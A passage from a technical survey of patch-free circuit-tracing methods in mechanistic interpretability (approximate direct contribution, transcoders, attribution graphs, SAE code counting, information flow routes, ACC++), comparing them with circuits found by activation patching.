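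Assumptions about the response can also restore identification, if they are strong enough. If the activations are Gaussian and vary in every direction, regressing the output on all of them at once recovers the average gradient exactly, even if the response is curved. But this requires far more prompts than any group in the experiment had, and the sparse feature strengths that SAEs produce are far from Gaussian. Another option is to assume that the output never responds to directions in which natural activations don't vary. That fixes the effect by ruling out every F_ζ, but it assumes away the possibility under investigation. A weaker assumption, a limit on how steep the response can be, would bound the size of the effect without determining its sign.

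The structure of transformers might supply a better assumption. A transformer rescales its residual stream before each layer processes it, so adding a linear term to its response doesn't generally yield another transformer of the same design. Some of the rival responses in the proof may therefore be ones that no trained network would implement. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which holds only for a class that includes those rivals, but Guo and colleagues don't offer a narrower class that would fit real models.

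*Position* describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale, without any intervention on the network. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. Successful recovery shows that the features are the right ones for describing the variation in the data, but not that the model computes with them. Establishing that requires examining the model's weights or changing the features during a run.

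## Case studies: tracing circuits through dictionary features without patching

Researchers can use a network's weights to trace circuits without patching. They fix the nonlinear steps at their values on one prompt, which makes the remaining computation linear. They can then split a dictionary feature's activation into contributions from earlier features, keep the largest, and do the same for those features until they reach the input tokens.

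In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through dictionary features without patching, using a small network trained on the board game Othello. They believed theirs was the first study to find interpretable circuits this way. By 2025, researchers were applying the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, but they still used interventions to confirm what they found.

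### Splitting a feature into earlier features

He et al. train a separate dictionary on each vector that the network adds to the residual stream: the token embedding and the output of every attention and MLP layer. They do not train dictionaries on the stream itself because dictionaries trained at different depths would use different directions, so subtracting the features at one depth from those at another would not show what a layer had added.

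Features in an attention layer's output are the easiest to trace. A head reads the residual stream at some token j, multiplies it by fixed matrices, and adds the result to the stream at token i, scaled by an attention weight between 0 and 1. If the attention weights stay at their recorded values, this is a plain sum over heads, tokens and features. Feature k at token j contributes

$$A_{ij}\; c_k\; (\mathbf{e}^\top W_O W_V\, \mathbf{d}_k)$$

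to the target feature at token i. Here A is the attention weight, c and **d** are the strength and direction of feature k, the W matrices belong to the head, and **e** is the target's row in the encoder. With an attention weight of 0.5, a strength of 4 and a value of 0.3 in the brackets, the contribution is 0.6.

This explains what the head moved but not why it attended to token j. He et al. also split the attention score, the number a head computes for each pair of tokens before normalising the scores into weights. The score is a product of the vectors at the two tokens, so it can be written as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. One head in the Othello network attends to the opponent's moves, and the pairs that contributed most to one of its scores combined a feature for "this move is White's" with a feature for "this move is Black's".

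MLP layers are harder because every neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. The common functions have the form z × σ(z), where z is the neuron's total input and σ(z) acts as a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues freeze the gate at its recorded value and treat the other factor as a sum over features. They call the result Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC):

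$$\text{ADC}(c_k\mathbf{d}_k) = \mathbf{e}^\top W_{\text{out}}\left[(W_{\text{in}}\,c_k\mathbf{d}_k)\odot\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\right]$$

The matrices are the MLP's input and output weights, **x** is its full input, and ⊙ multiplies neuron by neuron.

Suppose a single ReLU neuron receives 3 from feature A, 1 from feature B and −2 from feature C. Its total input is 2, so the gate is open and the neuron outputs 2. If the target feature reads this neuron with a weight of 0.5, it receives 1, which ADC divides among the three features:

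| Feature | Input to the neuron | ADC | What the target would lose without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The ADC values add up to exactly 1. They are right for B and C but too high for A. Removing A would take the neuron's input to −1, but a ReLU neuron can't output less than zero, so the target would lose 1 rather than 1.5. For ReLU, ADC multiplies each feature's contribution by the gradient, so it shares the weakness of gradient estimates when a change is large.

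### A circuit in Othello-GPT

The Othello-GPT of He and colleagues has 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters. It takes a list of the moves so far and predicts which moves are legal next, without regard to strategy. In Othello, when a player traps a line of opposing pieces between two of their own, the trapped pieces flip to that player's color. The input doesn't include the board, so the network has to compute who owns each square from the moves.

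The dictionaries contained features for the move just played, the owner of a square, empty squares and legal moves. These covered every type of feature that earlier researchers had found by probing Othello networks, and nobody had to specify them beforehand.

In one game, White plays b-4 at move 8 and flips a black piece on c-3, which lies on a diagonal between b-4 and White's piece on d-2. A feature in the second MLP layer indicates that c-3 now belongs to the player who has just moved. Its three largest contributors by ADC are features from the first attention layer, which retrieve the pieces played at moves 6, 7 and 8. These pieces form a white-black-white line, and He and colleagues conclude that the MLP acts as an AND gate on the three features. The third attention layer then copies the result into a feature for the surrounding squares, along with information from moves 6 and 7. Separate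 heads supply what White's moves and Black's moves established.

The account is easy to follow, and each step matches a rule of the game. But ADC gives each of the three inputs a share of a total, which doesn't establish that they form an AND gate. An AND gate should switch off when any input is missing, and testing that requires either an intervention or other games in which only two of the three conditions hold. The account is also incomplete, because the three contributors that He and colleagues name in the copying step supply only a small part of the target's strength. Most of the rest comes from many features with similar meanings.

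They checked ADC against direct patching, which they define as removing one earlier feature from a layer's input and rerunning only that layer. For each of ten games, they took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers, 180 features in all, and listed each feature's top five contributors by both methods. The average overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four members have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically agreed on about four contributors out of five.

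This supports ADC as a way to find what activates a feature in the next layer. It doesn't test whether the effects continue through later layers and change the predicted move. Testing that would require what He and colleagues call causal patching, which recomputes everything downstream. In their comparison, ADC and direct patching take the same order of compute, since both rerun one module for each earlier feature. Causal patching takes more because it reruns the whole model. The advantage they list over direct patching is that ADC never feeds the network unnatural activations. They write that they "do not claim overwhelming superiority" over patching dictionary features and recommend their method as an efficient alternative.

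### What a frozen gate misses

ADC does badly when a feature works by keeping a neuron inactive. Suppose a neuron lowers the target when active, feature D adds −3 to its input, and everything else adds 1. The total is −2, so the neuron outputs zero. Without D, the neuron would output 1 and lower the target. D therefore supports the target, but ADC gives it a contribution of zero because the neuron is inactive.

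He et al. argue that this matters less than it might seem. Suppression alone can raise a feature only as far as the network's constant terms allow, so a strongly active feature must also have contributors that ADC can detect. Their argument is plausible, but it suggests that the comparison with direct patching favoured ADC, since it used only the most active features.

An OR gate causes a related failure. A neuron can implement one as

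$$c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

If each input is 0 when off and 2 when on, then with either input on, the ReLU outputs zero and c is 1. All of that 1 comes from the constant, so ADC attributes c to the constant. He et al. suspect that this happened with one feature in the fifth MLP layer, where the largest contributors were two bias terms. They point out that patching can't identify both inputs of an OR gate either, because when one is removed, the other keeps c at 1. When only one input is on, however, ablation does identify it, because removing it drops c to 0, while ADC still attributes c to the constant.

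Splitting a token's attention score into feature pairs also leaves out the scores of the other tokens, which affect how much attention it gets. If a head attends to only two tokens and both score 2, each gets half the attention. If the second token's score drops to 0, the first gets 88%. The first token's own score hasn't changed, so splitting it into feature pairs would not explain the rise.

Some of the trouble may have come from the dictionaries. About 75% of the learned features in each dictionary were never active. In the late MLP layers, the number of features active at once approached 128, the size of the activation vector, so the descriptions there were hardly sparse.

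### Transcoders

ADC's gates also change from prompt to prompt, so a connection it finds on one prompt may be absent on the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP layer. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

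TC(**x**) is the prediction and **z** the list of feature strengths. Since one transcoder feature now does the work of many neurons, a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later layer at the same token by

$$z_s(\mathbf{x})\,\left(\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec},s}\cdot\mathbf{f}_{\text{enc},t}\right)$$

where the two vectors are the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. Only the strength depends on the prompt. If the product in brackets is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 2 on a prompt where its strength is 4, and 0.5 where its strength is 1. For effects that pass between tokens, the formula includes the attention weights, which Dunefsky and colleagues hold fixed as He and colleagues did.

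In May 2024, the Othello researchers made the same change in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), combining SAEs with transcoders so that they no longer needed a linear approximation of the MLP. They moved to GPT-2 Small and traced circuits for matching brackets, repeating earlier sequences (induction) and indirect object identification.

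Dunefsky and colleagues also devised a way to test explanations without intervening on the model. They picked random features from a transcoder in GPT-2 Small and tried to infer what each responded to without seeing the text that activated it. For one feature, the circuit led back to a semicolon at the current token and, before it, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons inside academic citations. The texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

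This is better evidence than a label written after reading the examples, because the researchers committed to an interpretation before reading them. Like any label, though, it covers only what activates the feature. The researchers report nine such studies and acknowledge that a more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic built the best-known version of this method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

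$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where **a** lists the feature strengths at each layer. The purpose is to merge repeated steps. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer.

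Substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones, on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. An explanation of a model that often gives a different answer would be of little use, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt:

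1. They run the original model and record its attention weights and normalisation factors.
2. They run the replacement with those values frozen.
3. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
4. They calculate every direct contribution from one feature, token or error term to another, or to an output logit.
5. They remove the parts with little influence on the output, typically about nine tenths of the nodes.

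*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is open-source software that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. It finds all the direct contributions to each target with one backward pass, and these are exact as long as the frozen values stay frozen.

The error terms guarantee that the corrected replacement's output on the prompt is identical to the original's, so this agreement isn't evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one ends there. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had led Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse.

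Frozen attention hides other mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model located that word. Similarly, a graph for the "Mary and John" prompt could presumably show "Mary" being copied, but not what the S-Inhibition Heads do. By default, the graphs also omit features that are inactive because something suppressed them, much as ADC omits suppressed neurons.

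Arithmetic is a more successful case. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains separate paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size. One set of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Another set promotes answers around 92, and together the two sets yield 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened and the size path was mostly unaffected. The model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The results supported the two-path explanation but showed that the apparent digit arithmetic was partly a coincidence.

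### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues intervene because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may compute its answer differently from the original. They also explain why some confirmations are weak evidence. If feature A contributes directly to feature B in the graph, inhibiting A will almost automatically reduce B, since the same fixed weights determine both the contribution and the reduction. Testing whether the effect continues to feature C and then to the output is more informative.

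An influence score predicts one feature's effect on another, including effects through intermediate features, by adding up all paths between them. If A supplies half of B's total input and B supplies 40% of C's, the path from A to C through B has a strength of 0.2. To test the score, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in downstream features. The rank correlation between influence and actual effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Influence also predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than either how strongly the feature was active or its direct contribution to the output.

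A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a useful guide to which interventions to try first. But influence scores ignore signs, so the result doesn't show how often a graph correctly predicts whether one feature will raise or lower another. The interventions also froze attention weights, as the graphs did, so any error from ignoring changes in attention would affect both the prediction and the test.

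A broader test applied the same change to the corrected replacement and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the activations in both had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The sizes of the changes matched less well, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Explanations that involve many layers are therefore the least reliable, and they are also the hardest for a researcher to check by eye.

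The interventions in the individual case studies were more lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, often had to push them to negative multiples of their normal strength, and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that a group matters, but they don't test a graph's finer predictions, such as how much each feature contributes.

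In June 2026, *DifFRACT* ran a similar comparison on FLUX.1 schnell, an image-generation model. It ablated features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's influence scores. The agreement was comparable to the 2025 language-model result, which suggests that the correlation is not limited to Anthropic's models or to cross-layer transcoders, since *DifFRACT* used per-layer ones. Like the 2025 study, it measured correlation and did not test whether the predicted effect sizes were right.

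### When the replacement uses a different mechanism

Transcoders bring back some of the ambiguity that access to the original weights removes, because researchers fit them to recorded inputs and outputs.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Chris Olah of Anthropic (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It normally learned the correct solution, which uses two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. He then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this list and output the whole answer at once.

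That feature gives the right output with fewer active features, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But it makes each of the first three outputs appear to depend on all three inputs, when each depends on only one in the real layer. Olah largely removed the problem by also training the transcoder to match the layer's gradients. He presents the work as preliminary, and notes that real networks may have gradients that a transcoder shouldn't match exactly.

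Cross-layer transcoders can also match a network's outputs while missing part of its circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, uses a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer works out the parts of the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, yet had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's circuit doesn't contain the connection between the layers, even though cutting that connection in the real network destroys the answer.

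The training objective encourages this shortcut because an already active feature can write to later layers with little added penalty, while a new feature in a later layer increases the sparsity penalty. A longer account of the experiments reports possible signs of the same shortcut in language models. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers.

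This second set of results is harder to interpret. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to merge repeated features into the earliest layer, so some concentration there is expected even if every circuit is right. More direct evidence comes from the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B had features involved in predicting "sell" that responded to varied prompts and could steer the model, but the cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent. The choice of transcoder would therefore have changed a researcher's conclusions about how the model recalls the licence.

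SAEs are not necessarily a better basis for circuits than transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two in a network whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors matched the true ones 52.6% better than the SAE's did, by average cosine similarity. This result fits the argument for using transcoders to describe computation, though the network's built-in sparsity may suit them particularly well.

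Other 2026 work shows why reconstruction error is a poor guide to a replacement's quality. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that transcoders can predict MLP outputs about as accurately as sparse versions of the original neurons, yet change the model's final predictions substantially more when they replace the MLPs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests diagnosing this by comparing three tests: giving every transcoder the original model's activations, letting errors from earlier layers accumulate, and replacing one layer at a time. If the transcoders captured the real mechanism exactly, all three tests would give similar results.

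A replacement model can agree closely with the original on narrower tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the original's top token 98.7% of the time on prompts from its memory tasks. *Circuit Tracing* reports 50%, but it excluded easy tokens, and the two figures aren't directly comparable. The XOR example shows that a replacement can match the original's outputs perfectly and still use the wrong circuit.

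### From individual circuits to an error rate

The explanations from these case studies are specific enough to test. Without the attribution graph, a researcher might not have thought to suppress the features for a final 6 and see whether only the last digit changed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point. A graph in which a "Texas" feature precedes the answer "Austin" is a hypothesis until researchers change the feature and observe the effect on the original model.

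These case studies can't show how often circuit hypotheses formed without patching are wrong, because researchers didn't choose the cases at random. Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on prompts where the computation didn't depend mainly on attention, and say that their graphs were essentially useless on many prompts where it did. They also scored graphs on 260 randomly sampled passages, but the scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. A graph could score well and still describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

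To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to sample prompts from a defined population, record a prediction from each graph before intervening, and count the failures, including prompts that yielded no clear explanation. This has been impractical partly because interpreting a single graph takes so much human work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the interpretation. It groups features by what affects them and what they affect, then uses a language model to describe each group and score how well the description predicts the group's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful advice, and steering those groups changed the model's behaviour. If the descriptions are accurate enough to generate predictions without a person reading each graph, most of the remaining work in measuring an error rate would be running the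 interventions.

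## Comparisons with circuits first found by patching

Measuring how often patch-free methods are wrong takes less work when others have already found a circuit by patching. Researchers can run a patch-free method without using any knowledge of that circuit, then check how much of it the method recovers.

These comparisons most often use the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, as the reference. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) recounts that Wang and colleagues found it with path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another along a chosen path, and that others later used it to judge automated methods. Comparisons often include two other tasks as well. In Greater-than, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In Docstring, a four-layer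 transformer without MLPs fills in the name of a Python function's next argument.

Most methods rank all the heads, so the result depends on the cutoff chosen. The ROC AUC, a common score that needs no cutoff, is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Counting codes that appear only on positive prompts

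In May 2024, O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, tried this with a very small sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each task they prepared 250 positive prompts, which the model can complete only by using the circuit, and 250 negative prompts with no right answer. A positive IOI prompt is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to". The negative version has "Andrej" in place of the second "Elon", so neither earlier name is a better answer than the other. The procedure has four steps:

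1. They run the model on the prompts and record each head's output, averaged over token positions.
2. They train the SAE on the outputs from ten prompts, half of them positive. It has 200 features, fewer than the 768 entries in each output, so it compresses the activations instead of expanding them.
3. For each head on each prompt, they keep only the number of the most active feature. This number is the head's "code".
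4. They count the codes that each head produces on positive prompts and never on negative ones, and rank the heads by this count.

Here is an invented example with two heads and four prompts of each kind:

| Head | Codes on positive prompts | Codes on negative prompts | Positive-only codes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 12, 12, 31 | 7, 5, 5, 7 | 12, 31 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 9, 3 | 3, 9, 9, 3 | none | 0 |

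A softmax turns the counts into 0.88 and 0.12, and any threshold between those values puts head A in the circuit and leaves head B out.

The count depends on how many different codes a head produces, as well as on how well they separate positive from negative prompts. Suppose head C produces code 4 on every positive prompt and code 8 on every negative one. It separates the two sets perfectly, but its count is 1, lower than head A's. Dividing by the number of distinct codes would give both heads the same score, 2/4 for A and 1/2 for C. O'Neill and Bui tried this, but it lowered the AUC on IOI and Docstring and raised it only slightly on Greater-than.

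O'Neill and Bui compared their ranking with three other methods. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automated method, tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can mask without harming performance, and head importance scoring uses gradients. For each of these three methods, the table gives the better of its scores from two kinds of ablation, while O'Neill and Bui's score uses the same settings on every task.

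| Task | SAE codes | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Greater-than | 0.832 | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Docstring | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |

The SAE method's lead on IOI is clear, since its score had a standard deviation of only 0.016 across training runs. Its lead on Greater-than is smaller than the standard deviation there, which was 0.058. On Docstring it came third. Tuning it for that task raised its score to 0.945, but this tuning can't be done on a new task because it requires already knowing the correct circuit.

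The competing methods' results also depend on what replaces the original activations, a choice the SAE method avoids. When ACDC used zeros instead of values from a contrast prompt, its AUC on IOI fell to 0.424, worse than chance. The SAE method also found both Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the correct name. ACDC had found them only with a threshold so low that it also included many irrelevant heads. The SAE method may do better here because counting codes doesn't depend on whether a head helps or hurts the correct answer.

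It is less clear that the SAE itself contributes much. O'Neill and Bui skipped it and ranked the heads by how far their average output differed between positive and negative prompts. This ranking did worse than the SAE with ten prompts, but with about 500 it reached an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and Greater-than, close to the SAE's scores. The SAE was trained on ten prompts, but its scores also drew on the full set, because the count uses all of them. On Docstring, however, the simpler ranking got worse with more prompts.

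O'Neill and Bui had to intervene to test whether the IOI heads they had found could do the task without the other heads. They left 40 heads intact, replaced the outputs of the other 104 with values from contrast prompts, and measured the logit difference.

| Heads left intact | Number | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All (the full model) | 144 | 3.55 |
| Reference circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| SAE circuit | 40 | 3.62 |
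| Random heads from outside the SAE circuit | 40 | −2.23 |

They describe their circuit as slightly worse than the reference because its logit difference is lower. But if the aim is to match the full model, their circuit's 3.62 is closer than the reference's 4.11. A bigger concern is that they chose the 40 heads by setting the threshold where agreement with the reference was highest, so the result doesn't show how well the method would do without one. (The best threshold was about the same for IOI and Greater-than, which suggests that it might carry over to other tasks.) At least 14 of the 40 heads lie outside the 26-head reference, and on Greater-than at least 20 of 29 lie outside a 9-head reference. Some of these extra heads may be real components that the reference omits, and others are probably mistakes that do little harm to the logit difference when left intact.

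The ranking needs no patches, but it does need negative prompts for contrast, and their wording matters. For Greater-than, O'Neill and Bui compared five kinds of negative prompt. The best kind put the end year in an earlier century, as in "The competition lasted from the year 1523 to the year 14", which has no sensible completion. Changing the starting year to end in 01 worked less well. They suggest this is because the model still has to find a number above 01. Unrelated sentences did considerably worse.

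### Following the largest contributions

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a single prediction back through the network without needing a contrast prompt. At each step, the residual stream is its previous value plus whatever the heads or the MLP have just added. If this sum is **y** = **z**₁ + … + **z**ₘ, they measure how much each vector contributes by how close it is to the total:

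$$\text{proximity}(\mathbf{z}_j, \mathbf{y}) = \max\left(\|\mathbf{y}\|_1 - \|\mathbf{z}_j - \mathbf{y}\|_1,\; 0\right)$$

$$\text{importance}(\mathbf{z}_j, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{\text{proximity}(\mathbf{z}_j, \mathbf{y})}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(\mathbf{z}_k, \mathbf{y})}$$

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the vectors are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1), which add up to (4, 2):

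| Vector | Distance from (4, 2) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| (0, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm starts at the top of the network, with the residual stream at the last token. It calculates the importance of everything that feeds directly into that vector, keeps whatever exceeds a threshold (0.03 in the main comparisons), and repeats this for each earlier vector it keeps. The result is a graph that leads back to the input tokens. Attention weights stay at their recorded values, as in attribution graphs.

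The third vector in the example has an importance of zero, although the total would have been (4, 3) without it. The measure can therefore miss components that mainly cancel what others have written. It also gives a head a high score for supplying a large part of the vector, whether or not that part helps to distinguish "Mary" from "John".

On IOI, the graphs consisted largely of heads from the patching circuit, but they also included several generic heads, which appeared on almost every prompt and were not in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Ferrando and Voita built graphs for contrast prompts with three different names and compared how often each head appeared in the two sets. This comparison excluded the generic heads, because they were equally common in both. It also excluded the Previous Token Heads, which do belong to the patching circuit.

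Whether the generic heads count as errors depends on the question. Patching with a three-name contrast excludes them by design, because they do the same thing on both prompts. An information flow graph includes everything that contributed much to the final vector, so the extra heads belong in it. But someone who wanted to know how the model picks "Mary" would have to use another contrast prompt to filter them out.

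For the greater-than task, the researchers who found the circuit had used contrast prompts with a starting year ending in 01. When Ferrando and Voita did the same, the important heads hardly changed, so the comparison didn't single out the "greater-than" heads. With a starting year ending in 00, those heads did become less important. They argue that a year ending in 01 still requires a comparison, since 00 would be a wrong answer, whereas any two digits can follow a year ending in 00. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on which template a person chooses.

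The result is weaker evidence against patching than they suggest. They compared their own graphs for the two contrasts and did not report patching with both. A head can also be equally active on two prompts but produce different outputs. On a prompt that begins in 1732, the relevant heads rule out numbers up to 32, and on one that begins in 1701 they rule out almost nothing. Patching can detect this difference even if a measure of activity can't. When O'Neill and Bui replaced the output of every head with its value on the 01 prompt, the probability of correct years minus that of incorrect ones fell from 77% to −40%.

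The disagreement still shows how much a circuit used as an answer key depends on its contrast prompt. Patching Greater-than with a 00 contrast might select a somewhat different set of heads, and a method that matched the existing key perfectly would then be partly wrong.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Neither of these methods explains why a head attends to one token rather than another. This selection is much of the mechanism in IOI, because the S-Inhibition Heads work by steering attention away from "John". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with ACC++. ACC++ is an improved version of attention-causal communication (ACC), which *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced.

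A head computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying the residual stream at both tokens by a fixed "query-key" matrix Ω. Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts, each of which links one direction to another. This is the singular value decomposition, and it lets one write the score as

$$\mathbf{x}_d^\top\, \Omega\, \mathbf{x}_s = \sum_k (\mathbf{x}_d \cdot \mathbf{u}_k)\;\sigma_k\;(\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_s)$$

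where **x**_d is the stream at the token that attends, **x**_s is the stream at the token it attends to, **u**_k and **v**_k are a linked pair of directions, and σ_k is the strength of the link. A term is large only if each token has a large component along its half of the pair. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), an earlier study, had found that some of these directions in GPT-2 correlate with features of words that matter for IOI.

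ACC++ combines this sum with the one that makes up the residual stream, so that each candidate explanation, or "signal", is what one earlier component wrote in one singular direction. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small has about 7,500 candidates. The algorithm ranks them by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the attention weight, then removes them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the algorithm's explanation of why the head attended to that token.

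Suppose a Name Mover Head scores ten tokens, giving "Mary" a 4 and the other nine a 0. The softmax turns these scores into an attention weight of 0.86 on "Mary". Franco and colleagues set the threshold for IOI at 2.5 divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.25 here. If the top-ranked signal contributes 2 to the score for "Mary", removing it reduces the weight to 0.45. If the next signal contributes 1, removing it as well reduces the weight to 0.23, which is below the threshold, so the search stops with two signals.

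To build a circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that write directly towards the right answer, finds the signals behind each one's attention, and repeats the search on the heads that wrote those signals. It can't trace back through MLPs, so a path that reaches an MLP shows that the MLP's output affected the attention, but not what caused that output.

The original ACC used a linear stand-in for the softmax, so its graphs included many components that ACC++ leaves out. On IOI, the average graph for GPT-2 Small shrank from 639 connections to 154 with ACC++, and for Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 to 215. The GPT-2 graphs still have 85 nodes on average, but each node is a component at one token position, so this count isn't directly comparable with the 26 heads in the circuit found by patching.

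Franco and colleagues report high overlap with the patching circuits for IOI, Greater-than and a gendered-pronoun task. Precision and recall were similar to those of ACC, whose circuits had scored about as well as those from patching-based methods. It is encouraging that the scores stayed similar when most of the connections disappeared, but this may also mean that overlap with a known circuit is a rather insensitive test, since it barely distinguishes graphs of such different sizes.

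Franco and colleagues then used a language model to describe each signal, based on the 40 pieces of text where it was strongest. A language-model judge checked the description against each of 40 examples, half with a strong signal and half random. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

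The standard is fairly lenient. The judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, compared with 50% for guessing and 76% for SAE features in earlier work. The share was also lowest in the largest model, which suggests it could be lower still in bigger ones, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Does recalculating one head count as an intervention?

Franco and colleagues define the search in ACC++ as a pair of interventions, written in Pearl's do-notation. The algorithm subtracts signals from a head's input and recalculates where the head would attend. Yet Franco and Crovella advertise the original method as "No counterfactuals, no patching, no SAEs" in their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*

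Other researchers define patching differently. He et al. called a similar operation on a whole layer "direct patching" and contrasted it with their own patch-free method. O'Neill and Bui, however, say that the patch-free method "still uses a form of attribution patching". Their claim has some basis, because the method's scores for ReLU neurons are gradient estimates.

ACC++ calculates the effect of the change only as far as one head's attention weights, whereas an ordinary intervention lets the rest of the network respond. It needs only recorded activations and the model's weights, so it is reasonable to call it intervention-free. But it is more useful to know how much of the network a method recalculates, because that determines what the method can show. Counting codes and measuring proximity recalculate nothing, ACC++ recalculates one head, direct patching recalculates one layer, and ordinary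 activation patching recalculates everything downstream.

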